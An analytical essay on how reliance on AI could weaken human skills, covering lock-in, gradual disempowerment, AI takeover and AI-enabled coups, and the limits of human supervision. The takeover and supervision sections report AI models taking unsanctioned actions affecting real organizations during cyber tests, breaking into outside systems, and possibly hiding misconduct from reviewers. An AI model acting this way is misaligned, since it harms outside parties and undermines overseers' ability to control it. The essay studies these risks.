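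People can understand their situation perfectly and still keep a bad system because of the harm that withdrawing from it would cause. Suppose that the faulty welfare system does 1 unit of harm a year, and that replacing it would do 6 units of harm through delayed payments and the expense of new staff. Over twenty years, a replacement would prevent 20 units of harm, so it is well worth doing. But a government that looks only four years ahead would count 4 units of harm prevented against 6 caused, and would leave the system alone.

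Now suppose that the cost of replacement rises by 1 unit a year as experienced staff retire. After fifteen years it is 21 units, and even a government that looks twenty years ahead will decide against replacement. The mistake becomes permanent through a series of decisions to wait, each of which may be reasonable given how far ahead the government looks.

The two obstacles need different remedies. A second AI system could take over the payments, which would avoid most of the disruption of leaving the first, but officials would still have to judge whether its objective was better. Experienced auditors could make that judgement, but they couldn't process two million claims by hand. Skill loss makes both obstacles worse, because the same experienced staff might have noticed the mistake and kept payments going during the change.

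Kaczynski's version, in which people turn the machines off, is too strong in one respect, because a society whose AI still works doesn't have to turn everything off at once. It could take back one office at a time and train new staff while the AI ran the rest. A society whose AI has just failed can't do this gradually. Lock-in is therefore easier to escape than collapse, unless the parts of the system are so entangled that nobody can change one without changing the others, or rivals would quickly overtake anyone who slowed down to try.

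Railways show that people can escape an entangled system. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that the United States once had more than twenty incompatible track gauges, and that such choices become hard to reverse because of sunk costs and the need for everyone to change together. Yet in 1886 the southern railways converted more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. Crews had spent weeks loosening spikes and adjusting wheels, then moved one rail three inches inwards. This was possible because thousands of workers knew how to lay track and the railway companies could agree on a date.

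### Losing influence while keeping skills

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a form of lock-in that doesn't require skill loss. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states currently serve human preferences fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it can't ignore all of them at once, and a company that treats its workers badly enough will lose them.

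As AI replaces human work and thinking, people lose the influence they had because companies and governments needed them. They can also lose influence as consumers and voters, since people without wages have less to spend, and a government that doesn't need its citizens has less reason to heed their votes. Losses in one area also spread to others. Companies that have replaced their workers can spend the savings on political influence and on shaping public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

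Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They would count this as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent. It could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) still treats it as similar to losing control of AI, because people would lose control over what happens to them.

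Their discussion of the economy mentions skill loss, but their argument doesn't depend on it. In a country where everyone kept the abilities they have today, economists, auditors and engineers could understand exactly how the AI-run government was failing them. People could still reason about the problem and coordinate, but nothing they did would make a difference. A strike wouldn't stop any work, and if they refused to pay tax, the government would run on income from its machines.

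Oil-rich states are a partial comparison. Many have well-educated citizens but don't rely on them for revenue, and few are democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast a government's need for its people's money. But Norway's government still needs people to work for it, and a government run by AI might not.

Some critics doubt that most people have as much power to lose as Kulveit and colleagues suppose. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 proposed changes to US policy. After controlling for what rich people and interest groups wanted, they found that average citizens had almost no independent influence on whether the government adopted the proposals. But later researchers pointed out that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about nine in ten of these proposals,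 so average citizens often got what they wanted anyway. That might happen less often if AI made the interests of the rich diverge further from everyone else's.

### What skill loss adds

Skill loss matters even if people can lose their influence with their skills intact, mainly because it affects when people notice the loss of influence and how long it lasts.

Competent people are more likely to notice a bad course while they still have some power. An economist who understands how a government raises money could warn that it will soon no longer need taxpayers, while taxpayers can still demand new rights in return for their support. If nobody understands public finance without AI, that warning has to come from an AI.

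Competence also gives people bargaining power. They can credibly threaten to stop using an AI system only if they could manage without it for a while. Citizens who can run their own hospitals and power stations are in a stronger position than citizens with the same legal rights who can't.

Skill loss could also make a long period of disempowerment permanent, because people might be unable to take back control even if it were offered. Suppose that after fifty years of this, a sympathetic leader offers to return control of the government to the public. Skilled citizens could accept, but people who had never run anything might have to refuse, or might accept and then hand the work straight back to the AI.

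Disempowerment can also cause skill loss. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) expects people to hand over decisions as AI gets smarter, until deciding for themselves seems illogical because the results are worse. He expects institutions to then resist human decisions. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court gives someone else control over a person's affairs, and argues that people will lose skills such as critical thinking. The comparison is apt because someone who makes no decisions has little chance to show they could make good ones. But courts do end conservatorships, and the person usually has a lawyer to argue the case.

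Sahoo describes how this could happen inside governments. AI systems that compete for attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow problems, so governments keep moving their best analysts to emergencies, and analysts who want to do long-term work leave. A government could rebuild this expertise, but Sahoo thinks it would rationally choose not to, because it would have to pay for the expertise year after year while an AI offered quicker answers for less money. This supports the premise of no relearning in a different way, since people could relearn but no institution would pay them to.

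In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as formal procedures for challenging AI decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. People need competence to use the procedures, so "by the time procedures are most needed they are most useless". This is a good objection to safeguards that exist only on paper. The dates are much less useful because they depend on the model's assumptions about an imagined future. Governments in the model also never learn from a scandal, although Australia's eventually did.

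### Could AI warn people and retrain them?

The easiest premise to attack is that only people would correct a bad course. An AI capable of running a civilization may also be able to recognize when that civilization is going wrong. For example, an AI that understood what people wanted could notice that the welfare system was driving away those it was meant to help. It could then tell the minister, suggest a better objective and train new auditors.

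Some critics of Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that powerful people would never lose control by accident if AI reliably did what its users wanted. Before shareholders put an AI in charge of their company, they could ask it whether they would still control the company in ten years. If the answer was no, they would choose a different arrangement out of self-interest. These critics worry more about the separate danger of a few people deliberately using AI to seize power.

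Defenders of the argument reply that anyone who took such advice could lose to competitors. Suppose one company tells its AI to make the company as strong as possible, while a rival adds the condition that people must stay in charge. If the condition slows the rival down, the first company may win, and its human managers may have no real control over it. The reply is weaker if both companies can survive, or if a government imposes the condition on both, as governments do with food hygiene and seat belt rules. Countries have no government above them, so they would need a treaty.

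It isn't clear whether AI would make treaties easier to reach. If two countries in an arms race each had a brilliant and loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might find a bargain that people had missed. They might also find cleverer ways for the countries to threaten each other, because an AI that is loyal to one country doesn't necessarily serve the interests both share.

People also struggle to check advice they aren't competent to judge. Following good advice needn't disempower anyone, so *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, distinguishes deference from disempowerment. Deferring to an AI is harmful if, for example, it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that aren't really their own. But people can't easily tell when their picture of reality is distorted, and a minister who knows nothing about welfare can't tell an excellent report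 on it from a merely plausible one.

People already trust experts they can't judge. Few patients can assess their surgeon's technique, but other surgeons can, and licensing boards and courts rely on them to do so. If no human surgeons were left, boards and courts would have to rely on one AI to assess another. That might work, but two systems with similar training could make the same mistake.

Some advice is easy to check without expertise. If an AI predicts that a new rule will halve waiting times by March, anyone can look at the waiting times in March. A minister could also have staff phone a hundred former claimants and ask why they stopped claiming. A track record built from such checks is good evidence about the AI's short-term predictions. It is much weaker evidence about the AI's judgement of whether a society will be better or worse in a century, because nobody can wait to find out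 and people disagree about what "better" means.

People also don't need expertise to know that they are hungry, frightened or in pain, which limits how far they can lose the ability to notice a bad course. Lock-in is therefore most plausible when nobody who could complain feels the harm, either because it falls on future generations or because it consists of missing out on something much better. Ord's uneducated child, for example, never learns what an education would have offered.

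Whether AI could save people from lock-in depends on whether it is trustworthy and whether people can tell. If it is trustworthy and they know it, they can follow its advice, and their lost competence needn't keep them on a bad course. If it is untrustworthy and they can tell, they at least know to stop relying on it, though they may find this too hard. The lock-in argument is strongest if the AI is subtly wrong and people can't tell. But people could also stay on a bad course with a trustworthy AI, if they couldn't tell that it was trustworthy and ignored its warnings.

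AI could also help people regain the competence to check it. The tutor that gave students hints in Bastani and colleagues' trial suggests that AI can support practice without replacing it. An AI could give trainee officials thousands of realistic cases, let them make mistakes without hurting anyone, and explain what would have happened to each claimant. Pilots already train similarly in simulators. Officials might learn faster this way than from a few overworked seniors.

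However, an AI teacher can pass on its own mistakes. If the AI that runs the welfare system also trained its auditors, they would learn to measure success by how many people stopped claiming benefits. They would be skilled by the AI's standards and still miss the problem. Trainees could guard against this by studying cases that people decided before the AI took over, if someone has kept the records, or by spending time with claimants, if someone thinks the visits are worthwhile.

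Retraining also takes time, and people have to want it. A trustworthy AI would be most useful if it warned people early, while experienced staff could still check the warning. If it waited until nobody could understand the problem, people would have to take both the warning and the remedy on trust.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička thinks that scenarios of gradual decline leave out how people would react. In his view, Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that worsens the damage but neglects feedback that slows or reverses it. The societies in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and he considers this unlikely because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance.

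His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. The Luddites lost after the government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The farm workers did better, although the courts transported hundreds of them to Australia. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years.

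Resistance to AI has already begun. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI systems with corrupted data, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which won limits on how studios could use AI. He adds that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier displaced workers.

These cases are evidence that people would resist a decline that hurt them, but weaker evidence that they could correct it. Breaking a machine requires courage and cooperation but no knowledge of what should replace it. A crowd could force a government to shut down the welfare system without knowing how to pay two million people the next morning.

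Resistance has also depended on the kind of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. The writers won because the studios couldn't yet make films without them. A strike is much less effective when nobody needs the strikers' work. People might also never strike if AI gave everyone enough to live on comfortably and nobody could point to a specific harm.

Jedlička's stronger point may be that countries differ. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, and he expects their paths to diverge. If even one large country kept people who could govern without AI, it would show others an alternative and could help train their officials. Lock-in would be worldwide only if that country made the same mistake, fell so far behind that no other country wanted to copy it, or lost its independence.

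He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause major social conflict between people who live off the AI industry and people who have lost their work or autonomy to it, and he doesn't claim that resistance would end well. Such a conflict might stop a bad course, but it could also destroy institutions that people would need to choose a better one. People who object early, while employers and governments still need them, can demand changes without a fight, and they probably still know enough to say which changes they want.

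## Would weakened people be easier to overpower?

A society could collapse or get stuck on a bad course without anyone wanting it to. In the takeover argument, someone does want to take control, and people who have lost their skills are less able to stop them. It has four premises:

- Contender: an AI system, or a group of people using AI, would try to seize power.
- Resistance matters: capable people could stop the attempt.
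- Weaker resistance: skill loss or dependence makes people less able to stop it.
- No other defence: nothing else makes up the difference, and the seizure lasts.

Weakness alone doesn't lead to conquest. Iceland has no army but has been independent for decades, because it has strong allies and few countries would gain much by attacking it. Enfeebled people could be just as safe if no contender for power appeared, or if something other than their own strength protected them.

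### What would make an AI a contender?

Bales lists ten conditions that bear on whether people would lose power to AI, and four of them concern goals. Some AI systems would have to pursue goals, and some of those goals would have to be broad, covering long periods and large scales. Making as much money as possible, for ever, is a broad goal, unlike giving advice on a single share purchase. People would also have to lack the control needed to keep these goals compatible with human flourishing, and the goals would have to give the systems a reason to seek power.

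Three more conditions concern ability. The systems would be much more capable than people at the relevant tasks, they would outnumber people, and people would voluntarily hand them a lot of power.

The remaining three concern circumstances. AI would have to be in a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to control people but still able to benefit from their work or be harmed by their resistance. Force would have to serve AI better than peaceful cooperation. And AI would have to acquire resources or abilities in ways that left people with less power.

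Bales doesn't think all ten conditions must hold for people to lose most of their power, or that people would certainly lose it if all ten held. He considers the existing arguments for the conditions speculative and leans towards scepticism about takeover.

Enfeeblement would make some of these conditions more likely. If people get worse at a task, AI can far surpass them without improving, and people who can't do a job have little choice but to hand it over. Force would also be less risky for an AI if people didn't know how to fight back. Bales points out that people might retaliate against an AI that attacked them, perhaps by trying to shut it down with the help of other AI systems.

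Whether AI systems have broad goals or seek power depends mostly on how developers build and train them. Enfeeblement has little effect on this, though it could matter if the developers themselves lost competence. Otherwise, predicting a takeover requires separate evidence that an AI system would attempt one.

Weakness might even protect people from the kind of takeover in which an AI controls them. An AI has less reason to do that if people's work is useless to it and they can't interfere with its plans. This isn't very reassuring, because an AI with broad goals might still take the land and energy that people need to live, and it wouldn't have to control anyone to do so.

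Current AI systems sometimes exceed their instructions, though this is far less than seizing power. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This is evidence that developers don't fully control what their models do. It is much weaker evidence about whether models have broad goals of their own, because the model was given a narrow task.

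Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. Companies publish scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. The contender premise is therefore uncertain in both directions. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't automatically support the others.

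### Carelessness and weak resistance

Andrew Critch and David Krueger connected enfeeblement to other AI disasters several years before most of this evidence existed. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), they call an AI "prepotent" if it would transform the world in a way that people couldn't stop. They worry that people who rely on AI for most physical and mental work could become worse at making decisions, and then mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations.

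Critch and Krueger think enfeeblement might make developers more likely to fail to recognize how powerful an AI is, fail to notice that its goals conflict with human survival, or release it by accident. It might also raise existential risks from other technologies. They don't include deliberate release in this list, presumably because someone who wants to do harm isn't making a mistake. They also don't estimate how large the effect would be.

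In this account, enfeebled people are more likely to create a contender through carelessness. Critch and Krueger also describe how an AI already in use could become unstoppable without changing, because people had become less able to control it. Their example is a war that destroys resources and cooperation. Skill loss could have the same effect more slowly. Suppose engineers approve an AI system in 2030 because they could run the power grid without it. If they have retired by 2050 and nobody has replaced them, the reason for approving it no longer holds.

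Dependence also makes resistance harder. Critch and Krueger note that people may be politically unable to turn off an AI that is deeply embedded in something like food distribution. A contender that controlled such a system could use it as a threat. In the earlier food-stock example, the country whose farmers could produce more without AI would have three more months to regain control, and its government would be less tempted to surrender at the start.

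Some sceptics think human weakness is a reason to worry less about takeover. They argue that serious harm is more likely to come from people believing hype or making poor decisions with AI than from a superintelligent machine, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the argument from human frailty. They may be right about which harm will come first, but people who trust AI too readily would also be easier for a contender to overpower.

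### Contenders of middling strength

Human skill matters most against an opponent of moderate strength, because a weak one would fail even against unskilled people and an overwhelming one would defeat even skilled people.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a contender tries to seize power. If it would succeed 10% of the time against capable people, the overall risk is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If it would succeed 30% of the time against weakened people, enfeeblement raises that risk to 3%. But if the contender is much stronger, and would succeed 95% of the time against capable people and 96% against weakened ones, enfeeblement raises the risk only from 9.5% to 9.6%.

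These numbers are invented, but a simple formula produces the same pattern. Let p be the contender's chance of success against capable people, and suppose that weakness multiplies its odds of success by k. Its new chance is

kp / [1 + (k − 1)p].

The increase is largest when p is 1/(1 + √k). If k is 4, weakness matters most when the contender would otherwise have had a one-in-three chance, which rises to two in three. A 1% chance would rise to only about 4%, and a 99% chance to about 99.7%.

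Weakness could also make a takeover attempt more likely, because a contender that expects to lose to capable people may decide not to try. If the chance of an attempt rose from 10% to 20%, and the chance that it would succeed rose from 10% to 30%, the overall risk of a takeover would rise from 1% to 6%.

Other AI systems might protect people who couldn't protect themselves. Bales suggests that if several powerful systems were competing, people could ally with some against others. If people had a strong and loyal AI ally, their weakness would matter little, just as Iceland's lack of an army matters little because it has strong allies. But people usually keep human allies by offering something in return, such as trade or military bases, and enfeebled people would have less to offer. An AI built to protect people wouldn't need anything in return, but people would have to know that it really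 was built that way.

### Coups that nobody can refuse to join

Some people could also use AI to seize power. Skill loss matters less in this case, because others can lose their ability to resist while keeping all their skills.

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor. Officials refused to carry out his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike stopped the city's trains and cut off its water and electricity. Kapp gave up within days. In August 1991, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed soon after commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament in Moscow.

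Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. They describe three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone at an AI company could secretly have its systems built to serve one person. And a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, weapons design or hacking.

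If machines under Kapp's command had run Berlin's trains, waterworks and ministries, the strike would not have stopped them, however skilled the strikers were. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to gradually lose the leverage that comes from being needed for such work, even if nobody plans a coup. A coup leader could exploit the loss before most people had noticed it.

A leader wouldn't have to automate a whole army to stage a coup. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In established democracies, soldiers rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. A small force of robots without that loyalty might be enough if the human units hesitated.

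This danger requires AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. The AI systems that existed when Forethought published its analysis were far less capable. At least some kinds of coup would also require governments to put these systems in charge of important institutions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect most armies to be cautious, but they think a government could hurry because of a war or an arms race.

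A coup in one country would usually fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Ordinary dictators have to keep their generals and police loyal, and they eventually die. A dictator with an AI workforce could replace even close allies, and might leave behind AI systems that went on enforcing the same goals. If the country led the world in AI, its new rulers might also dominate other countries. Forethought argues that each of these is possible, but a permanent worldwide dictatorship would require all of them.

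Skill loss and dependence could still make such a coup easier. Citizens who rely on the ruler's AI for food and medicine have more to lose by resisting, and officials who don't understand AI are less likely to discover that a system serves someone other than the government. Forethought recommends measures that don't require the whole population to remain skilled: governments and legislatures should build the technical expertise to oversee AI companies, and armies should buy AI from several independent suppliers.

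AI systems could take over the power to refuse if developers trained them to follow the law and reject orders to help with a coup. But it would be hard to specify when they should refuse, because judges, generals and politicians may disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis. Refusal also doesn't always protect democracy. In 1920, for example, German army leaders declined to send troops against Kapp's rebels.

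Reducing the risk of one kind of takeover can also increase the risk of the other. A completely obedient AI would never seize power for itself, but it would be an ideal tool for a would-be dictator. An AI that could refuse a dictator's orders might also refuse legitimate ones, so people would need good reason to trust its judgement. Forethought adds that a plotter might wrongly believe an AI was loyal, carry out a successful coup, and then lose power to the AI.

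### Can people still check AI's work?

AI allies and AI soldiers would be safe only if someone could predict how they would behave in a crisis. People already find AI's work hard to check, and the reasons for this differ in what they imply about enfeeblement.

Sometimes the people checking don't look carefully. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a legal case in which a lawyer filed citations of non-existent cases without noticing, and the trial court relied on them in its order. An appeal court later threw the order out. Invented references have also got past reviewers at leading conferences. Looking up the citations would have exposed these mistakes, so they are evidence of misplaced trust more than lost ability. The appeal also shows that a careful checker can correct mistakes that several others missed.

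Other checks require expertise. Someone can check in minutes whether a court case exists, but may need years of practice to recognize a subtle flaw in a program. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers understood less of a tool when AI had helped them use it, which is more direct evidence that reliance on AI can weaken supervision.

In some fields, AI's work may be too good for experts to assess. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the safety organization FAR.AI, mentions tests on which models already outperform the experts who grade them. People could therefore lose the ability to supervise AI without getting any worse at their jobs.

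METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a related problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026). The evaluators still saw the model occasionally misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success to focus on. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. People could still judge the model, but they needed harder tests to do it well.

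There is also far too much AI activity for people to read. After four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Reviewing those at one minute each would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work. The search found no other incidents as serious as the four already known.

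Even highly skilled people couldn't do that work by hand, but they still have to decide where to look. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident because it left out the relevant files. Anthropic came across those files while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risks from its models. Such a review might be useful, but it can't replace an independent one.

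AI checkers may work better in combination. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. Litvak had created the seven errors that every system missed by deleting information from a paper. This suggests that AI systems can partly make up for one another's mistakes but may share a weakness at noticing missing information. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the results don't show whether a system found more errors only because it raised more objections overall.

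Even skilled supervisors need access to evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but other experts can't check most of the evidence behind them.

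Rein (2026) writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. This advantage for supervisors may not last. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening. If evidence becomes harder to find or interpret, supervision will depend more on the supervisors' skill.

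### How long would human skill matter?

In October 2026, METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behaviour (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to safeguards or to training meant to make the models behave well. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions.

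If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, people are safe from current AI systems partly because those systems would probably fail if they tried to overpower us. That protection will shrink as AI improves. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If AI does more of that research, AI systems could grow stronger faster, and human researchers might get less practice at understanding them.

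Timing is a serious problem for the takeover argument. Most people could take a generation to lose essential skills, whereas AI might go from being too weak to take over to being overwhelmingly powerful within a few years. In that case, either a takeover would happen before general enfeeblement made much difference, or people who were still capable would prevent it by controlling AI early.

Enfeeblement could still matter if contenders remained in the middle range for longer. A contender's chances depend on its lead over its opponents, so even a very capable AI might have only a moderate chance against similarly strong AI systems. A contender could also appear after decades of safe AI, perhaps because a developer made a mistake with a new model or a government decided to use its AI against its citizens. By then, people might have lost the ability to run essential services without the contender's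 help.

The relatively few people who supervise AI could lose their skills much sooner than most people, because they work with it every day. Newcomers to the job may learn to examine an AI's work only by asking another AI. This loss of skill would barely show up in a survey of the whole population, but it could affect the risk of takeover more than a decline in everyone else's abilities.

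## Would a safe and comfortable humanity without skills be a catastrophe in itself?

Reliable and benevolent AI would remove every danger described so far. It wouldn't break down, keep people on a bad course or let anyone seize power. People could be healthy, rich and safe, but there might be hardly anything they could do well and few decisions left for them to make. The flourishing argument is that this would still be an existential catastrophe. It has four premises:

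- Value of agency: skill, achievement and self-direction are a large part of a good life.
- No substitute: nothing available to people would replace them.
- Universal and lasting loss: nearly everyone loses them for good.
- Sufficient size: the loss is large enough to count as existential.

The first premise is much easier to accept than the last. *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay in Scientific American, predicts that people will get worse at making judgements, have fewer lucky encounters and practise critical thinking less. Humanity would survive, but "our way of existing will be impoverished". The essay calls this danger existential only in a philosophical sense, because it affects abilities that people consider essential to being human. That could be a real loss and still be far smaller than losing most of the value humanity's future could have had.

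### Would happy people be missing anything?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers usually sort theories of what makes a life good for the person living it into three groups. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain count, desire theorists think people's lives go well when they get what they want, and objective-list theorists think some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

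For a hedonist, skill is valuable only because of the pleasure it brings, so losing it would do harm only if people ended up bored, ashamed or frustrated. If AI kept everyone amused, they might judge that period the best in human history.

John Stuart Mill tried to give skill a larger role. He thought some pleasures are better in kind than others, so the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. Reading Shakespeare takes practice, and people without it would miss that pleasure. But critics have long replied that this isn't really hedonism, because if two pleasures are equally intense and last equally long, something other than pleasantness must make one of them better.

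The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment in *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would seem to write a great novel or make a friend, and would never know it wasn't real. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life, partly because they want to do things, not just experience doing them.

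Most people refuse the machine, but perhaps not for Nozick's reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes two surveys in which 84% and 71% of people preferred reality. But when Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in the machine, only 13% chose to leave it. Dan Weijers asked about a stranger who had already spent half their life in the machine, and 55% thought the stranger should choose pleasure over reality.

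People may therefore prefer whatever life they are used to, which makes it hard to learn much about enfeeblement by asking them. People today might dislike the idea of a life without skill because it is unfamiliar, just as people born into such a life might dislike the idea of effort.

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, thinks this problem doesn't defeat Nozick's argument, because the argument depends on whether plugging in would be best for someone rather than on what people would choose. Bramble finds it highly intuitive that plugging in wouldn't be best. Some philosophers try to explain such intuitions away, including Roger Crisp, who suggests that early humans who valued accomplishment for its own sake became better hunters, which earned them more food and higher status. If so, achievement may seem valuable in itself only because it was once useful. Bramble replies that anyone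 who argues like this should say which intuitions they still trust. Evolution presumably gave people their liking for pleasure too, so the same reasoning could cast doubt on the intuition that pleasure is valuable.

The experience machine is an imperfect comparison, because enfeebled people would live in the real world with real friends. Nozick also mentioned a closer one, a "result machine" that produces in the world any result its user would have produced. If a doctor used one, her patients would recover and her garden would thrive without her doing any of the work. Nozick found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about such machines. Yet people happily use small result machines, such as dishwashers, so the objection must depend on how much of a life the machine takes over and which parts.

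### People who come to want less

On a desire theory, enfeeblement would clearly be bad for a surgeon who still longed to operate. It is harder to explain what is wrong once people no longer want to do anything difficult. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described how people adjust their wishes to what they can have, like the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

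A woman born in 2100 might never learn anything difficult, and never want to, while AI grants her every wish. If well-being means getting what she currently wants, her life could hardly be better.

Desire theorists have tried several ways of avoiding this kind of conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a problem with each. One way is to add up all the satisfied desires in a life, so that someone with few desires has little well-being. But Derek Parfit pointed out that a drug could then improve people's lives just by giving them a strong craving for it every morning, as long as it was free and always available. Another way is to give more weight to desires about the shape of one's whole life. But an orphan who grew up in a monastery may want to remain a monk only because he doesn't know what life as a cook or a gardener is like, even if one of those lives would be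 better for him.

Desire theorists usually then ask what people would want if they were fully informed. If the woman knew what playing the cello was like, she might long to do it, or she might still prefer the sofa. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and most wants to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Desire theorists seem to have to accept that counting grass is the best life for her.

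A strict desire theorist can't say that cello lessons would benefit the woman now, even if she would want to play once she was informed, because the lessons wouldn't satisfy any desire she has. Desire theories therefore support the first premise mainly for generations that still want to be capable. Their frustration might be severe, but it would end when they died, and the flourishing argument requires a lasting loss.

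Objective-list theories fit the argument best. Their lists commonly include friendship and knowledge, and many philosophers would add achievement or running one's own life. Thomas Hurka defends a version in which things are good for people because they develop human nature, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. On this view, people who never exercised their abilities would lack part of a good life, however cheerful they were.

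Critics find this elitist, because it lets philosophers tell contented people that they are missing out. One compromise is that skill benefits people only if they want or enjoy it. But then losing a skill that nobody wants or enjoys would do no harm, so the compromise faces the same problem with the woman on the sofa.

### Losing self-direction

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook argues that losing autonomy would be a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate". He thinks that even if AI acted in humanity's best interests, people who let it decide for them would live as "happy slaves". He takes the phrase from slave owners in the American South, who defended slavery by claiming that the people they enslaved were content. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

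Douglass's testimony doesn't establish Krook's conclusion that people without freedom can't be truly happy. It shows that slave owners, who had strong motives to misjudge how enslaved people felt, were wrong about it. People who ask an AI to plan their week aren't living under threat of violence, and the comparison doesn't show that they would secretly be miserable.

In Krook's more useful example, a self-driving car refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party on a rainy night because the roads are dangerous. The owner has lost a decision that mattered. If the car warned the owner but drove to the party anyway, the owner would still be in charge despite doing none of the driving. Similarly, a rich Victorian who couldn't cook a meal or dress without a servant still had plenty of autonomy. Skill and self-direction are separate parts of the first premise, and people could lose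 most of one and keep the other.

The claim that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy also seems too strong. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. People who let a car drive itself lose a little freedom, and many would reasonably accept that in return for fewer deaths. Krook is mainly concerned about people who give up decisions in every part of life, and he admits it is unclear where to draw the line. But if safety can compensate for a small loss of freedom, he needs to explain why nothing could compensate for a large one.

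### Losing the capacity to care

In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) argues that Russell has misidentified what is most at risk. Rousse thinks the greater danger is that people will lose the capacity to care, by which he means being involved in the world in such a way that things matter to them. He treats caring as a set of skills that people have to practise, and describes four of them.

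- Receptivity is the capacity to be struck by something before working out whether it is useful, as people are when they fall in love. An AI that offers a menu of suitable options leaves less room for this.
- Linguistic articulation means turning a vague sense that something is wrong into words that others can act on. The phrase "sexual harassment", for example, helped women organize against it. People who let AI write their arguments may never find out what they think.
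- Commitment under uncertainty is the willingness to stake oneself on a person or a project without any guarantee. People may get out of the habit if an AI always recommends the safest choice.
- Conscientious coordination is the work of making requests and promises, keeping them, and repairing the damage when someone doesn't. AI agents that arrange everything between themselves would take this work away.

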